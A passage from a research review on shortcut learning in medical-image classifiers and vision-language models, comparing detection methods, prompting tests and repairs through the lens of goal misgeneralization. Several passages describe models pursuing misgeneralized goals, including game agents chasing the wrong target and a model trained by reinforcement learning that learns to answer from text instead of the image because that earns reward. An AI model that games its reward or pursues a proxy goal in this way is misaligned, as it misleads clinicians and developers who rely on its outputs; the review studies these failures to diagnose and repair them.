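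*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanation methods may be able to detect an unknown shortcut. It compares the methods using a new score that applies to any type of explanation. The two results are compatible if an explanation contains a trace of the shortcut that a calculation can detect but a person tends to overlook.

### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

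Combining the maps from many images is one way to rely less on visual inspection. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduces a method for this called OSCAR, which compares three networks. The first is the network being tested, such as an effusion detector that might use the patient's sex. The second learns to predict sex. The third learns to detect effusion from data in which sex and disease are unrelated.

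For each network and each test image, OSCAR divides the saliency map into regions and ranks them by importance. It takes the median rank of each region over all the images, which leaves one list of ranks per network. The suspect network and the sex network will both pay some attention to the chest, so a plain correlation between their lists would mean little. OSCAR therefore uses the balanced network's list to predict each of the other two, and correlates what is left over:

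ρ = corr(e_suspect, e_sex)

Here e is the difference between a region's actual rank and the rank predicted from the balanced network. A high ρ means the suspect network differs from the balanced one in the same regions as the sex network does.

The researchers tested this on chest X-rays from CheXpert, using a training set of 4,975 women and 25 men with effusion, and 4,975 men and 25 women without it. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the choice of regions. It fell towards zero as they added more men with effusion and women without it. The results were stable when they retrained the networks from different random starting points.

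OSCAR can therefore detect a cue that no one can see, which an auditor looking at one map at a time can't do. But it needs a record of the trait for every patient and enough data to train a balanced network. It also measures which regions of an image networks use, not what information they use from each region, so two networks could rely on the same region for different reasons, as the optic disc shows.

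### Making a trait easier or harder to use

A more direct approach is to change how much information about a trait a network encodes and see whether its errors change. Brown and colleagues did this with a method they call ShorT, for shortcut testing. They attached two outputs to the same network, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, and varied how the age output affected training. Positive settings pushed the shared layers to represent age more precisely, while negative settings pushed them to discard it. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

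The researchers measured how much each network encoded age by freezing it and training a linear model to predict age from its features. For the effusion task, predictions from an ordinary network's features were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age. They then measured how much the true and false positive rates changed with age, and checked whether this unfairness was greater in networks that encoded age more strongly.

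In the original NIH data, where patients with an effusion were only about three years older on average, the rank correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.22, so networks that encoded less information about age were slightly fairer. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 when the researchers selectively removed patients to widen the age gap to 11 years, and it disappeared when they eliminated the gap. This is good evidence that the method responds to shortcut learning.

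The experiment also shows why finding a trait in a network's features isn't enough to show that the network uses it as a harmful shortcut. The researchers compared networks whose features predicted age about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. The disparity per decade of age was 1.6% in networks trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on the biased data. These percentages are changes in odds, taken from a logistic model, so a 47% rise would take a sensitivity of 80% to about 85%.

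ShorT can also suggest that a model's unfairness doesn't come from a shortcut. Patients with acne in a dermatology dataset were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients, the network encoded age strongly, and it was considerably worse at detecting acne in older people. These are the usual signs of a shortcut, but changing how strongly the network encoded age didn't significantly change the unfairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients, too few examples of it in that group, or poorer labels. The first two would be failures of ability.

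That verdict is less certain than it seems. The correlation for acne was −0.18, with a p-value of 0.07, while the correlation that counted as a shortcut in the effusion data was −0.22, with a p-value of 0.02. The two correlations are close in size, but their p-values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Brown and colleagues say that the method tests whether a shortcut is present and doesn't measure its strength.

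### Probing the layers

Linear probes can also show where in a network a shortcut appears. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) used prediction depth, which is roughly how early in the network the final answer becomes readable. It found that a shortcut's visual complexity was related to the depth at which it appeared and to how much the network relied on it.

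In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) followed this up with 2,914 chest X-rays, half of them showing a collapsed lung. They added either faint noise across the whole image or a small square in a fixed or varying position. After training, they attached probes to several layers and measured each probe's confidence, the distance between its output and 0.5. Compared with a network trained on clean images, the noise made probes on the earliest layers far too confident. The squares had little effect until the later layers, presumably because recognising a shape takes more processing than recognising a change in texture.

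They also measured how much the network's sensitivity differed between patients whose images followed the training pattern and those whose images broke it. A gap of 1 means the network caught every collapsed lung in the first group and none in the second.

| Link between shortcut and label in training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut added | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
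| 75% | 0.445 | 0.387 | 0.201 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

As expected, the gap grows as the shortcut becomes more reliable. However, the network in the first row never saw the noise in training and still had a gap of 0.131. On skin images, the network trained without noise had a gap of 0.409, larger than the 0.253 for a network trained with noise that matched the label 75% of the time. Boland and colleagues suspect that noise destroys useful texture. A large gap can therefore mean that a cue has damaged the evidence the network needs, which is closer to a missing ability than to a wrong goal. The false alarms on moles marked with ink could have the same explanation.

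Pedersen and colleagues applied the probes to real shortcuts in MedCLIP. They froze its image network and trained 17 probes on NIH X-rays to detect a collapsed lung. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for patients with a drain and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. The probes' confidence stayed low until the thirteenth of the network's 16 blocks, then rose sharply for patients with a collapsed lung. The researchers think this indicates a localised shortcut, since drains resemble the squares.

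This is weak evidence. Confidence also rose at the same block for collapsed lungs without a drain, so the later layers may simply be where the collapsed lung itself becomes recognisable. The synthetic experiment used a network trained on clean images as a comparison, but no such network exists for MedCLIP. Confidence also doesn't show which diagnosis a probe favoured. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the probes were more confident when a drain was present, but they could have been more sure of "no disease" or more often confident in a false alarm.

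The drain labels were another problem. For patients without a collapsed lung, they came from a network that other researchers had trained. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five odd images from their data and found that three showed a small drain but were labeled as having none. Five images chosen for being odd can't give an error rate, but such mistakes affect patients with a drain and no collapsed lung, who are needed to test which of the two a model is detecting. In PadChest, one scanner's group in the test set contained only four collapsed lungs, too few to draw conclusions about that scanner.

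### Combining many detectors

Cajas and colleagues put 20 detection methods into one software package, SHORTKIT-ML, hoping that agreement among them would be more reliable than any single result. They first tested 12 of the methods on artificial features. When they required at least seven of the 12 to agree, there were no false alarms on features without a shortcut. They then ran 13 of the methods on features from chest X-ray networks.

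However, three of the methods flagged a shortcut in every artificial dataset, including those that had none. On CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 methods detected the patient's sex. Without the three unreliable methods, this falls to three to five out of ten. For race, the number falls from six or seven out of 13 to three or four out of ten.

Cajas and colleagues argue that disagreement between methods is informative. For example, linear probes detected sex but not race, while other methods detected both, which might mean that the networks represent race in a more scattered form. However, the methods that most often gave positive results on the clinical data include all three that always do, and a fourth that always did on artificial features with 512 dimensions. The evidence that the probes missed something real is therefore weaker than the number of positive results suggests.

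Like Brown and colleagues, the researchers warn that a network can encode a trait without relying on it, and OSCAR's experiments confirm this. A probe predicted the patient's sex from the biased effusion network with an AUC of 0.924 and from the balanced one with 0.909, although the balanced network was far more accurate on its worst group.

### Which methods measure unused ability?

These methods probably reveal little about ability, and several don't detect reliance on a cue either. A shortcut detective shows only that a dataset contains a cue, and a probe shows only that a network's features contain it. The best evidence of reliance comes from experiments that change only the cue, such as adding a tag to an X-ray, swapping its side markers or drawing on the skin around a mole.

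Even clear evidence that a model relies on a shortcut does not show whether it can also do the intended task. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a tag changed the predicted class of more than 85% of images, but a network that had learned nothing about bones would react the same way.

OSCAR includes a step that its developers present as a repair but that comes close to a test of ability. They used the saliency results to find regions associated with the shortcut, then scaled the network's features down in those regions and up elsewhere. They tuned only two numbers and left the network's own weights unchanged. In a task where networks had to recognise blond hair but had learned to rely on gender, this raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. Applying the same scaling in the wrong places left it at 21.1% on average. To improve this much without retraining, the network must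 already have computed a good deal about hair.

On chest X-rays, the same reweighting of image regions raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% for another. By this test, the effusion networks had little unused ability. But effusions appear in different places in different patients, and the signs of a patient's sex are spread across the image, so reweighting regions may be the wrong way to find unused ability.

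Masking could also test ability if researchers added a step. They could freeze a network trained on complete X-rays, refit its last layer on a few hundred images that show only the lungs, and do the same with the pretrained network it started from. If the first network did much better, it had learned something about lungs from the complete X-rays that it wasn't using. Sourget and colleagues' networks trained on lungs alone show that such images contain enough information. But those networks were trained on tens of thousands of lung images, so their success doesn't show what the networks trained on complete X-rays had already learned.

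The table includes the experiments on ink and last-layer retraining for comparison.

| Method | Must someone name the shortcut in advance? | Best documented success | Does it separate a wrong goal from a missing ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External test | No | COVIDx network fell from an AUC of 1.00 to about 0.60 at other hospitals (Zhang and colleagues) | No |
| Matched test set | Yes, and it must be on record | Hip fracture AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.52 (Badgeley and colleagues) | No, a score near chance fits both |
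| Model given only the confounders | Yes, and they must be on record | Hospital variables alone predicted hip fractures with an AUC of 0.89 (Badgeley and colleagues) | No |
| Shortcut detective | Yes | Found contrast and sharpness cues in COVIDx (Zhang and colleagues) | No, it tests the dataset |
| Masking | No, but the relevant region must be known | Pneumonia AUC of at least 0.74 without the lungs (Sourget and colleagues) | Not without a refit |
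| Saliency map | In practice, yes | Highlighted a planted hospital tag (Adebayo and colleagues) | No |
| TCAV | Yes | Led warned participants to reject a faulty model (Adebayo and colleagues) | No |
| OSCAR | Yes, and it must be on record | Tracked reliance on sex as the training data became more balanced | Partly, through its reweighting step |
| ShorT | Yes, and it must be on record | Detected age shortcuts in deliberately biased data (Brown and colleagues) | Partly, it can point away from a shortcut |
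| Layer probes | Usually | Located planted noise in early layers and squares in later ones (Boland and colleagues) | No |
| SHORTKIT-ML | Yes, and it must be on record | No false alarms on artificial data when seven of 12 methods had to agree (Cajas and colleagues) | No |
| Changing one cue in the same image | Yes | Ink raised false alarms from 17 to 58 of 107 benign moles (Winkler and colleagues) | Partly, if the AUC stays high with the cue present |
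| Last-layer retraining | Usually, to balance the images | Recovered clothing features from networks with a worst-group accuracy of 0% (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Yes, if the starting network gets the same refit |

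## Does the distinction fit models that can be prompted?

Researchers have to refit part of a classifier to find out whether it has an ability it isn't using. A vision-language model, which joins an image network to a language model, also accepts instructions in ordinary language. A user can ask it whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, then reword the question without changing the model's weights. Shah and colleagues count rewording as tuning, so if a new prompt made the model correctly read images it had misread before, the model would have had the ability all along.

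These models can also take shortcuts that an ordinary classifier can't, because the wording of the question can suggest the answer. Answering from the text resembles goal misgeneralization if the model can read the image, but hides a missing ability if it can't.

### Questions that don't need the image

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six collections that developers use to test medical vision-language models. They tested models on the complete questions and on versions with parts removed. The table gives the average accuracy of 13 configurations of open models on the six collections, and the accuracy on 1,000 questions that they later selected and repaired.

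| What the model receives | Six collections | Repaired subset |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 26.59% |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |

On the six collections, adding the image raised accuracy by less than nine points. This shows that text is enough to answer many of the questions. As Wang and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the models ignore an image when they have one. A doctor could also answer some of these questions from the patient's history.

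The audit grades the evidence for each suspected shortcut on four levels. A cue that a rule or a language model flags, for example because the correct option is much longer than the others, is only a candidate at first. The evidence is stronger if models can still answer the question without the image, or from the options alone. It is stronger still if models do worse after someone removes the cue and leaves the medical content unchanged. It is strongest when medical experts confirm that the edit kept the question valid and weakened the shortcut.

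To test the length cue, the researchers edited the options in 306 questions so that the correct one no longer stood out by its length. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. This shift towards the edited options is good evidence that length influenced the answers. A model's own mentions of a cue are less reliable evidence. When the researchers erased arrows, circles and similar marks from the images in another 200 questions, some models that had often mentioned the marks lost little accuracy.

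The repaired subset comes closer to testing whether models can read the images. Without the image, accuracy was 5.21%, far below the 20% expected from guessing in one of the three source collections. One likely reason is that the researchers selected questions partly for difficulty and for dependence on the image, which favours questions where the text points to a wrong answer. With the image, accuracy rose to 26.59%, so the image clearly affected the answers, but not enough to make the models useful.

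Wang and colleagues also classified 70 wrong answers on the subset by their main cause. They attributed 15 to misreading the image, 21 to faulty reasoning or failure to combine the evidence, 29 to defects in the questions or data, and only two to a shortcut. Missing ability therefore explains far more of these errors than a wrong goal does, partly because the researchers had chosen and edited the questions to remove shortcuts.

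A test of image reading is badly specified if models can pass it without the image, whatever they have learned. Developers who use such a test only to measure a finished model get a misleading score. But if they reward the same kind of answer in training, the model may learn to rely on text because that earns the reward, and then the training is badly specified too.

Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes an experiment on this second problem. The researchers compared a vision-language model with two copies they had trained further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They trained one copy on text alone and the other on images with text. The copy trained with images had the highest accuracy of the three, 58.8%, but it changed its answer in only 39.8% of cases when the researchers substituted an unrelated image, compared with 48.2% for the original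 model. On questions about microscope slides, the copy trained on text was right 56% of the time with the correct image and 65% with a wrong one.

In one example, the researchers asked whether a patient's liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. The copy trained on text noted the mismatch in its written reasoning but didn't use that information in its answer, which described the liver as normal. But recognising a chest X-ray is much easier than assessing a liver, so the example doesn't show that the model could have answered correctly from the right scan.

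### Changing the image and keeping the question

Removing the image forces a model to use the text, while swapping it for another image shows what the model does when it has both. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked five vision-language models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A model that uses the image should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

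| Model | Correct answers changed, same-answer image | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The top three models use the image, but they kept about half of their answers when these should have changed. Poor image reading, rather than the wording of the question, may explain many of these unchanged answers. The difference between Gemma's two figures corresponds to reading the replacement images correctly about 65% of the time, if both answers count equally. A model that looked only at the image and read it that poorly would also fail to change many of its answers. The task is possible, since two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems in the study scored between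 50% and 73%.

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, and Mistral's answers changed about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it was reversed. In these tests, neither showed any ability to read the X-rays. For LLaVA-Med, a researcher could check for a hidden ability by recording the probability it gives to "yes". If that probability were reliably higher for diseased patients than for healthy ones, the model would be ranking patients correctly and only its threshold would be wrong, much as with the skin network that raised false alarms on inked moles.

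As a small prompting test, Lotfinia and colleagues also reworded the question in the style of a radiologist. They measured the share of correct answers that changed when they blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the disease. With the new wording, this share rose from 17.5% to 22.4% for Qwen3-VL and from 33.5% to 36.9% for MedGemma, fell from 29.8% to 28.2% for Gemma, and stayed at zero for LLaVA-Med. The test found little evidence of an unused ability, though one rewording is too few to rule it out.

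Vision-language models can also write a whole report, which gives them more room to mention diseases that usually occur together. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models on two collections of chest X-rays in which the diseased regions are marked. They call it a direct shortcut when a report still mentions a disease after they hide the region that shows it, and a contextual shortcut when a model stops reporting a disease that is still visible after they hide other diseases in the image. How often these shortcuts occurred varied considerably between models and between the two collections, and the models that wrote the best reports were not always the ones that relied most on the right regions.

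Neither result shows whether a model can read the image. A direct shortcut could come from a model that mentions fluid around the lungs in nearly every report, or from one that detects fluid well but also infers it from an enlarged heart. Comparing their reports on unaltered X-rays of patients with and without fluid would tell these two models apart. A contextual shortcut points more towards a missing ability, because the visible disease alone was not enough for the model to report it. However, a black patch can also cause errors in a model that has never seen one.

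Prompting would add a useful check here. After hiding the other diseases, a researcher could ask the model directly about the region still visible instead of requesting a full report. If the model then identified the disease correctly, and did not report it in healthy patients, it could interpret that region but had failed to use that ability when writing the report.

### Chest drains in models that match images with text

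Some vision-language models match images with text instead of writing answers. CLIP, a widely copied design, has one network for images and one for text, and training brings their outputs for a matching image and caption close together. To detect a disease, a researcher checks which of two short descriptions has an output closer to the X-ray's. The descriptions work as a prompt, since anyone can reword them without retraining the model.

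Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models of this kind, using the name of the disease in one description and "Chest No Findings" in the other. They compared performance on collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain. Five of the six did better with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. (The measure combines the share of flagged patients who are ill with the share of ill patients flagged, and adjusts for how common the disease is.)

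CXR-CLIP was the exception, but its lack of a gap is not evidence that it is robust. Its AUC for collapsed lungs on another collection was only 0.45, and a model that detects neither the drain nor the collapsed lung will perform equally badly on both groups.

For the other five models, as in the earlier drain studies, the gap may only mean that collapsed lungs are harder to see when there is no drain. One of the five, MedCLIP, shows some sign of ability, because Pedersen and colleagues' final probe of it did almost as well on cases without drains as on cases with them. But they trained that probe on tens of thousands of X-rays, far more than a light tuning test would use.

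Sourget and colleagues used the same pair of descriptions throughout, so they did not test whether better wording would help. One could replace "Chest No Findings" with a description of a chest drain in a patient whose lungs are fully expanded. Both descriptions would then fit an image with a drain, and only the state of the lung would distinguish them. If this reduced false alarms in patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung, and the model still detected collapsed lungs without drains, it would show that the model had an ability the original wording left unused. If it didn't, the result would be weak evidence about the image network, because the text network might have failed to represent the longer description correctly.

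### Prompting current models to use the image

The most direct test of prompting so far is *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers used software to paint over lesions such as polyps and tumours with plausible tissue. For comparison, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. They asked nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether the lesion was present.

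The models were right on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images that showed a lesion. They also reported a finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the 219 images in which the lesion was gone. None of them reported a finding on a plain grey image, so the question alone did not cause this. Something else in the picture must have contributed, perhaps the organ, an instrument or remains of the lesion.

Traces of the lesion left in the erased images explain some of the models' positive reports. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of these images and saw the finding in 16. The nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%) on the 20 images that the two doctors accepted as free of it.

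The researchers tested three of the models, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 150 cases under six prompting conditions. In the standard condition, the models could enlarge part of the image and adjust its contrast before answering. The others included a warning to be cautious, solved examples, the highest reasoning setting and the highest image resolution. Across all conditions, the models reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of the erased lesions.

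A fall in such reports would not have been enough to show better use of the image, because a warning can make a model say "no" more often to everything. Gurram and colleagues therefore calculated an evidence sensitivity gap,

ESG = P(denied | lesion erased) − P(denied | edit elsewhere)

where "denied" means that the model answered "absent" or declined to decide. A model that always says "no" has an ESG of zero, as does one that says "no" whenever it notices an edit. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B shows why this matters. It reported only 12.8% of erased lesions, far fewer than Gemini 4 Argon (41.1%), but it was right on just 55.3% of the images with a lesion, and its ESG was 0.297 against Gemini's 0.470.

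Under the six prompting conditions, the ESG stayed between 0.250 and 0.500. The models therefore used the lesion to some extent, but no prompt made them use it reliably. This counts against a simple wrong-goal explanation, in which the model reads the image well and only needs the right instruction. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because nobody can try every prompt.

The wording of the question may still matter. In colonoscopy images from which a polyp had been erased, the nine models answered "yes" an average of 26.9% of the time when asked about a polyp, and 52.4% when asked about any abnormality. But the two questions were asked about different images, and "yes" can be a correct answer to the broader one if the image shows another abnormality. Asking both questions about the same images would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

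### What further training recovered

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on images with lesions erased, images edited elsewhere and unedited images without lesions. They froze its image network and adjusted only the language model by training a small set of added weights. The share of erased lesions that the model still reported fell from 42.0% to 9.6%, its accuracy on images with a lesion rose from 75.8% to 84.9%, and its ESG rose from 0.338 to 0.758.

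The image network did not change, so its output must already have contained the information that separated the two kinds of edited image. The language model had not been using that information properly. The result resembles a successful last-layer refit in this respect, but it is a less strict test because the training began with 16,000 images and the added weights could learn much more than a single layer can.

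The improvement did not carry over to ordinary images. The researchers tested the model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames. Each pair came from the same video and had one frame with a polyp and one without. They calculated the share of polyp-free frames in which the model denied that a polyp was present, minus the share of polyp frames in which it did so. The result was 0.243 both before and after the training. So the model had become better at noticing that a lesion had been painted over, but no better at telling whether an unedited frame contained a polyp.

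Adding about 3,600 unedited colonoscopy frames and more chest X-rays to the training did help. On 116 pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training images, the resulting model scored 0.612, compared with 0.362 for the original model and 0.526 for Gemini 4 Argon. The image network's output must therefore have contained information about real polyps too. But the language model may have learned to recognise polyps from these thousands of examples, so the result doesn't show that it could already do so.

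Further training can also create a new failure. In one test on chest X-rays, the model trained on edited images answered "absent" for all 100 collapsed lungs. Its first stage of training had included only four images of a collapsed lung, and the answer to 80% of the questions that named the condition was "absent". The model may therefore have learned to answer "absent" whenever a question mentioned a collapsed lung. The researchers repeated the training with X-rays of 150 patients who had a collapsed lung and 150 who did not. The new model found 53 of the 100 collapsed lungs and raised five false alarms among 100 other patients.

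That is a large change for 300 additional patients, and it suggests that the "no" answers did not come from an image network unable to detect the condition. The evidence that the model can read lungs would be stronger if many of the 53 patients had no chest drain.

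## Does naming the failure change the repair?

Gurram and colleagues' model needed only 300 additional chest X-rays to start finding collapsed lungs. A repair this small is more likely to work if a model has an ability but uses it badly than if the ability is missing or the labels reward the wrong thing. Repair studies can test this prediction, although most researchers want to improve a model rather than explain why it failed.

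### What each diagnosis predicts

Suppose a network detects chest drains when it should detect collapsed lungs. If it has misgeneralized its goal, it already computes useful evidence about the lung. Retraining it on a small set of images in which drains no longer predict a collapse should then be enough to make it use that evidence. This kind of repair has helped game-playing agents. The CoinRun agent improved when a small share of its training levels had randomly placed coins. The agent that gathered too many shields stopped doing so when Shah and colleagues lengthened its training games from 25 steps to 100, so that it also met situations with no monsters left.

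If the network can't recognise a collapsed lung, the same images will stop it from relying on drains, but its diagnoses will be no better than guesses. Its developers would need sharper images, more reliable labels or many more examples.

Repairing a specification failure requires changing what the model is trained to predict. If X-rays taken after a drain has re-expanded the lung are still labeled "pneumothorax", balancing the data won't help. Developers who want to find untreated patients would have to drop those images or relabel the data for a target such as "collapsed lung, not yet drained". Shah and colleagues advise checking the training objective before trying to prevent a wrong goal.

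Ngo and colleagues argue that confusing the first two diagnoses can do harm. They describe an agent with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. Improving the predictions makes the agent more capable, but if the scores are biased, it also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

An image classifier has no such components, but a routine remedy can still make the problem worse. Boland and colleagues trained networks on skin images in which added noise matched the diagnosis 85% of the time. With ordinary training, sensitivity differed by 0.274 between images that followed this pattern and images that broke it. Randomly rotating and flipping the training images, a standard way to improve performance on new data, increased the difference to 0.677.

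### Correcting the scores without retraining

In September 2026, Kina and Petersen proposed the repair that changes least, which treats shortcuts as a calibration problem. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often the disease occurs. In their training data, 75% of patients with a drain had a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of patients without a drain, so a calibrated model starts from a much higher probability whenever it detects a drain.

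Their remedy is to recalculate each probability as if the disease were equally common in both groups. If *r* is the model's probability, π_g the prevalence in the patient's group and π* the common prevalence, the new probability is

f(r) = (π*/π_g) · r / [ (π*/π_g) · r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) · (1 − r) ]

With π* set to 50%, this divides the odds of disease by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for patients without one. A patient with a drain and a probability of 60% drops to 33%, while a patient without a drain rises from 40% to 67%, so the second patient now ranks above the first. In practice, Kina and Petersen left the network unchanged and fitted a separate correction curve to each group's validation images, giving ill and healthy patients equal total weight.

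The test used a network trained on CheXpert. The AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 among patients who broke the training pattern (a collapse without a drain, or a drain without a collapse). It fell from 0.995 to 0.73 among those who followed the pattern, because the drain no longer helped.

This is good evidence that the model already had the ability. A correction curve of this kind normally keeps patients in the same order within each group, so it can't add skill at reading lungs. The original scores must already have ranked patients moderately well once the effect of the drain was removed. Fitting two curves to 577 validation images is also very light tuning. Last-layer retraining did worse on the same task, reaching 0.56 on a combined score that stays low if either AUC is low, compared with 0.73 for recalibration. Poor results from last-layer retraining are therefore weak evidence that an ability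 is missing.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. With so few, the choice of patients alone could move an AUC of 0.73 by about 0.14 in either direction. The method also overcorrected in some models. With MedSigLIP, a frozen foundation model, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 for patients who broke the pattern but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 for those who followed it. In the corrected model, a drain apparently lowered the predicted chance of a collapsed lung.

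Recalibration also requires a person or another program to check whether each new patient has a drain. With these prevalences, a mistake would make the estimated odds of disease wrong by a factor of nine. The automatic labels that Pedersen and colleagues inspected missed small drains, so such mistakes are likely.

Recalibration's success doesn't show that the original objective was sound. Ordinary training had rewarded the network for treating drains as evidence, and recalibration replaces the prevalence the model should assume. This slightly changes the target and also uses an ability the network already had, so the result supports both the wrong-goal and the specification diagnoses.

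### Retraining the whole network

Most other repairs change the features too. In February 2026, Müller and Berens published a benchmark of feature disentanglement, which tries to keep evidence about the disease separate from evidence about the shortcut. Their network reduced each image to four numbers. Two of these, z₁, fed the disease prediction, and the other two, z₂, fed a prediction of the confounder. Training minimised

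L = L_cls + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where L_cls is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, D measures how strongly the two pairs of numbers depend on each other, and λ sets how much that dependence counts. The researchers tried three versions of D: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy. They also tried adversarial training, which adjusts the features until a second classifier can no longer read the confounder from them. The simplest method was rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations so that the shortcut stops predicting the label.

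The experiments used three datasets, each with a different shortcut: stroke thickness in handwritten digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays with pleural effusion, and an artificial filter in retinal scans with drusen, which are deposits under the retina. In training, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of images. The table gives AUCs for the two medical tasks on balanced test images and on a reversed set, in which 95% of the images broke the training pattern. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could tell a patient's sex from the numbers meant for effusion, where 50% is chance.

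| Training method | Effusion, balanced | Effusion, reversed | Drusen, reversed | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
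| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |

For effusion, rebalancing did nearly as well as the best methods, even though the patient's sex could still be recovered from the features fairly often. The network could evidently stop relying on sex without losing the information. Combining rebalancing with distance correlation had a clearer advantage on the retinal scans. Training the combination on the X-rays took three minutes, compared with two for rebalancing alone and 52 for the mutual information method.

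How much a repair helped depended on how often the shortcut matched the label. With the digits, no method helped much until the match exceeded 85%, but at 98% the best methods raised the AUC on reversed images by 25 to 30 points. On the retinal scans, the gains at 98% reached 40 to 50 points. For effusion, several methods already helped when the match was between 70% and 85%.

Müller and Berens trained each X-ray and retinal network from random initial weights, so a repaired network's success can't show what the ordinary one had learned. The ordinary network's scores are more informative. If the balanced test set has about as many men as women, roughly half of its pairs of one ill and one healthy patient are of the same sex. Even if the ordinary network ranked every pair correctly when sex pointed to the right answer, its AUCs of 0.79 and 0.46 imply that it also ranked about 87% of same-sex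 pairs correctly. This assumes the two test sets are equally difficult.

That is almost as good as the repaired networks' 0.88. The ordinary network could probably detect effusions about as well as they did, and the repair mainly removed the effect of sex. On this estimate, the effusion network's failure looks more like a wrong goal than it does from its AUC of 0.46 alone.

This impression depends on which repair is tried. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* reports that reweighting image regions only modestly helped other effusion networks that relied on patients' sex, and suggests that the reweighting may have been applied at the wrong layer.

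### Learning from a clean teacher

When a shortcut matches every label, rebalancing has no rare images to repeat in which the two disagree, so someone has to supply images without the shortcut. Boland and colleagues trained a small "teacher" network on such images, then used it to guide a "student" network trained on the larger, biased dataset, a technique called knowledge distillation. They attached linear probes to the inner layers of both networks and penalised the student when its predictions differed from the teacher's at each depth.

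The table shows AUCs for detecting a collapsed lung after training with a perfect shortcut. In three columns, the shortcut appeared equally often in ill and healthy test patients. In the column marked "clean images", it didn't appear at all.

| Shortcut added in training | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, clean images | Teacher guides output only | Teacher guides inner layers too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
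| Noise over the whole image | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.606 | 0.689 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.533 | 0.599 | 0.640 | 0.747 |
| Square in a varying place | 0.554 | 0.704 | 0.684 | 0.761 |

A network trained without any shortcut had an AUC of 0.754 on clean images. The network trained with the moving square came close, at 0.704. It had learned to recognise a collapsed lung but relied on the square when it was present. The network trained with noise scored at chance on clean images, so its output showed no such ability. The labels and X-rays were the same in both cases, so whether a failure is diagnosed as a wrong goal or a missing ability can depend on the shortcut as much as on the disease.

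The results of the repairs roughly match the prediction. Guiding only the output worked best for the moving square and worst for the noise, where the network probably had more left to learn. This evidence is only suggestive, because both versions of the method retrain every layer. The distilled student's success also can't show that the ordinary network had a hidden ability, since the teacher adds information from images that the ordinary network never received in clean form.

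With only 56 clean skin images, the teacher still substantially reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut. For the X-rays, about 140 images from the student's own institution worked better than about 400 from another. But the student's results noticeably worsened when the noise or the fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's images of collapsed lungs. All the shortcuts tested were artificial, and a real one, such as a patient's age, would be much harder to exclude.

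### Is a competent failure more dangerous?

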